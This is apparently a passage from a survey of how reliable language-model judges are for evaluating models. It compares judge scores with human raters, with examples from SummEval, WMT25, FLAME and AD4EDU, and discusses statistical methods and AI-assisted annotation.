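Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. In SummEval, three experts and five crowd workers separately rated the same 1,600 summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared both sets of ratings with the scores of one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Across four criteria, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowd workers' ratings at 0.03 to 0.07.

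Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the workers were not answering at random. But their scores varied mainly with the article being summarised. Differences between the 16 systems explained only about 1% of the variation, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18–34% for the experts. Comparing training methods requires raters who can distinguish between systems, so low agreement with this crowd is no reason to reject the judge.

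The experts could see each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones, which probably made them look more consistent. Narayanan claims only that the two groups measured different things, not that the experts were right. Anyone who reports a judge's agreement with people should therefore say who those people were.

A language model judge that gives consistent scores isn't necessarily accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were also too high by an average of 23 points on a 0 to 100 scale. However, the answers came from a very weak model, and larger judges may do much better.

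#### Faults that users notice

Users sometimes notice faults that are hard to see from the answer alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether a judge recognises when a model has corrected such a fault. In one experiment, a language model damaged good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with simulated user feedback and once without. A second experiment used complaints from real conversations.

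The researchers selected cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault. They then showed a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the question and both revisions, but not the feedback. The judge could choose either revision or call a tie, and the table shows how often it preferred the corrected answer.

| Model that revised the answers | Artificial faults | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |
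| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 54% |

A judge with this weakness could make training on user feedback look useless or harmful even if the training fixed the faults users reported. The figures for real complaints are less certain because another LLM judge decided which revisions had fixed the fault. Its decisions matched human checks well for artificial faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). Human raters who saw only the question and the two revisions might also miss many of these faults.

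### Ranking models

LLM judges do better at ranking whole systems than at scoring individual outputs. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that strong LLM judges were the best at identifying the better of two translation systems. On individual segments, older metrics that compare a translation with a reference did better. The organisers found this surprising and could not yet explain it. The LLM judges' random errors on single segments probably cancel out over a whole test set.

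Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for one-sentence interpretations of teacher interviews in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* A Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge broadly followed human ratings of five models, but its scores for individual excerpts often differed from people's, particularly when the meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to eliminate weak models rather than to replace human raters. People rated only 12 responses from each model, too few to say much about how models of similar quality compare.

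Calibrating a judge on human labels can help, as it apparently did for Reflection's Beam model, but developers have to collect those labels first.

#### FLAME: more wins and more false facts

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined how SFT and preference training affect factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers, then applied DPO to pairs of answers that the SFT model had judged. On 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, a GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 72.9% of the time.

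The researchers measured accuracy with FActScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each against retrieved text. The table shows averages per answer.

| Prompts | Share of facts correct, SFT → DPO | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7% → 42.3% | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 |
| Factual prompts from AlpacaEval | 38.6% → 41.6% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 |
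| FAVA, a mixed set of factual prompts | 54.4% → 52.9% | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 |

DPO increased the number of false facts on all three sets, although the share of facts that were correct fell on only two and rose on the third. Its answers to the AlpacaEval prompts were also 64% longer. The judge may have been right to prefer these answers, since they contained more correct facts too, but the win rate did not show that they also contained more false ones.

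Lin and colleagues then changed both training stages to discourage false claims. On the factual AlpacaEval prompts, the resulting model made 25.5 false claims per answer, compared with 34.6 for ordinary DPO, and slightly more correct ones. Yet it won only 51.2% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model across all 805 prompts. Less than a third of the prompts were factual, which limited how much gains on them could raise the overall win rate. Still, judging by the win rate alone, the new method would seem to have changed very little. Both measures were automatic, so human fact-checkers would still need to confirm the size of the improvement in accuracy.

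#### AD4EDU: judges that disagree about DPO

*AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) trained models to write audio descriptions of lecture slides for blind and low-vision students. It used SFT on descriptions written by stronger models, then DPO, mostly on pairs that a Gemini judge had ranked using the video. Swapping the order of the descriptions changed the judge's preference in 14.7% of the pairs it ranked, so some of the training signal was unreliable. The table shows how DPO changed the scores of nine models.

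| Measure | Change from SFT to DPO |
|---|---|
| chrF and BERTScore, similarity to reference descriptions | Lower for all nine |
| CLIPScore, match between text and image | Higher for all nine |
| LLM-AD-Eval, an LLM judge | Higher for seven |
| Mechanical checks of accessibility rules | Lower for all nine |

The researchers also compared SFT and DPO versions of one model on 150 moments from lectures. A GPT-5.5 judge with a detailed rubric gave the DPO version an average of 6.32 out of 10 and the SFT version 5.37. But in direct comparisons by two other language models, neither version had a significant lead. The 95% intervals for SFT's win rate were 39–71% and 47–78%. A developer could therefore report a clear gain from DPO or no gain, depending on the choice of judge.

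No human rater compared the SFT and DPO models' descriptions. The four blind or low-vision raters judged 400 other pairs. On those pairs, the two language models used as judges agreed with a given rater 65.6% and 67.4% of the time, while the other raters agreed with that person 64.1% of the time. By this measure, the language models did as well as another human rater, but that standard is easy to meet because the raters' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14.

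The comparison with people revealed a specific fault in the rubric. In pairs that differed in length, the GPT-5.5 judge agreed with only 16.5% of raters' preferences, because raters liked the longer descriptions that the accessibility rules penalised. It agreed with 89.1% of their preferences about whether a phrase such as "this term" made clear what the lecturer was pointing at. Raters heard each description separately from the lecture, so their preference for length might weaken in real use, where a long description could cover the lecturer's voice.

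### Finding the same errors

It is harder for automatic systems to locate errors than to rank models. WMT measures how well they locate errors with a character-level F1 score, which is high only if a system marks most of the characters that raters marked and few others. Lavie and colleagues illustrate the task with an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian", translated as "I don't speak Spanish!". If a rater marks "I" and "Spanish" (8 characters) and a system marks "speak Spanish" (13 characters), they share 7 characters. The F1 score is 2 × 7 / (8 + 13), or 67%. If the system also gives the wrong severity, it receives half credit and scores 33%.

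Almaghout and colleagues report that the best automatic systems in the 2025 task scored 9–13%, while human annotators scored 47%. Lavie and colleagues' own report describes "significant gaps with human performance" and large differences between languages. The human score also shows that two people often mark different words.

Almaghout and colleagues had four language models mark errors in translations from WMT's 2023 data, and the results show which errors are hardest to mark correctly. The table gives F1 scores for marks that overlap at least partly and share a category or severity.

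| Error | Two human annotators | Best language model and a human |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Any major error | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Any minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The best model agreed with a person on mistranslations as well as another person did. It did much worse on minor errors, which matter more as systems improve and make fewer serious ones. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it low for the three open models, so these scores may underestimate what current judges can do. At least 80% of the character positions the models gave for errors did not match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead.

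As with overall scores, how well an error detector performs depends on the human annotators it is compared with. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared two automatic detectors with several groups of annotators. The detectors covered 81–85% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, but only 33–44% of those found by highly skilled professional translators using a more thorough procedure. WMT's raters marked only 21% of the errors the professionals found. A detector can therefore appear close to human performance because the human annotation is incomplete.

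### Combining judges and raters

A judge that cannot replace raters may still reduce the number of ratings a study needs. Calderon and colleagues mention a family of statistical methods, including prediction-powered inference, that use human labels to correct estimates based on a language model's labels. Suppose raters compare answers to $n$ randomly chosen prompts, and the judge evaluates those prompts and a much larger set. The estimated win rate is

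$$\hat p=\bar h_n+\lambda\,(\bar g_N-\bar g_n)$$

where $\bar h_n$ is the win rate according to raters, $\bar g_n$ is the judge's on the same prompts, $\bar g_N$ is the judge's on the larger set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. A constant bias appears in both of the judge's win rates and cancels out.

The number of human ratings saved depends on how often the judge agrees with raters on individual prompts. If the judge and the raters both give win rates near 50%, there are no ties, and the larger set is big enough, $n$ human ratings combined with the judge's ratings give about the same precision as $n/[4a(1-a)]$ human ratings alone, where $a$ is the rate of agreement.

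| Agreement with raters | Value of 200 human ratings |
|---|---|
| 66% | 223 |
| 75% | 267 |
| 90% | 556 |

At the level of agreement in AD4EDU, thousands of free judgements would add only about as much information as 23 more human ratings. At 90% agreement, the judge would supply more than half of the information. So agreement on single answers matters even when researchers care only about the overall ranking.

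#### Machine-proposed errors

When raters count errors, a language model can propose marks for them to accept, change or delete. Almaghout and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of this approach. Zouhar and colleagues found that raters with AI assistance agreed more often and marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without it. Filtering out error-free segments in advance also cut the annotation budget by 24%. Riley and colleagues found that revising automatic marks improved annotation quality and cut annotation time by up to 12%.

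The additional marks may be real errors that raters would otherwise have missed, or some may reflect anchoring, in which raters accept suggestions they would not have made themselves. Higher agreement doesn't distinguish between the two, because raters who start from the same suggestions will tend to agree even when the suggestions are wrong.

Assistance can bias a comparison between models even if raters never accept a false suggestion. Suppose a baseline and a new model each make 100 errors, and unassisted raters find half of each model's errors. The assistant finds 80% of the baseline's errors but only 40% of the new model's, perhaps because it was developed on text like the baseline's. If raters and the assistant miss errors independently, assisted raters will find about 90 of the baseline's errors and 70 of the new model's, so the new model will appear more accurate even though both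 made the same number of errors.

| How raters work | Baseline errors found | New model errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Without assistance | 50 | 50 |
| Confirm suggestions and search as carefully as before | 90 | 70 |
| Confirm suggestions and stop searching | 80 | 40 |

The assistant helps raters find more errors in both models' answers if they also keep searching themselves, but it makes two equally faulty models look different. If raters rely on it completely, the new model appears to make half as many errors as the other.

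To detect this, researchers can have a separate group mark a random sample of both models' answers without suggestions. They can also add false suggestions and remove some correct ones, then measure how often raters notice. Segments that the system labels error-free need a separate check, because otherwise nobody would see the errors it missed. In Almaghout and colleagues' tests on long segments, the F1 score for identifying error-free text was at most 0.15 for any language model and 0.10 between two people.
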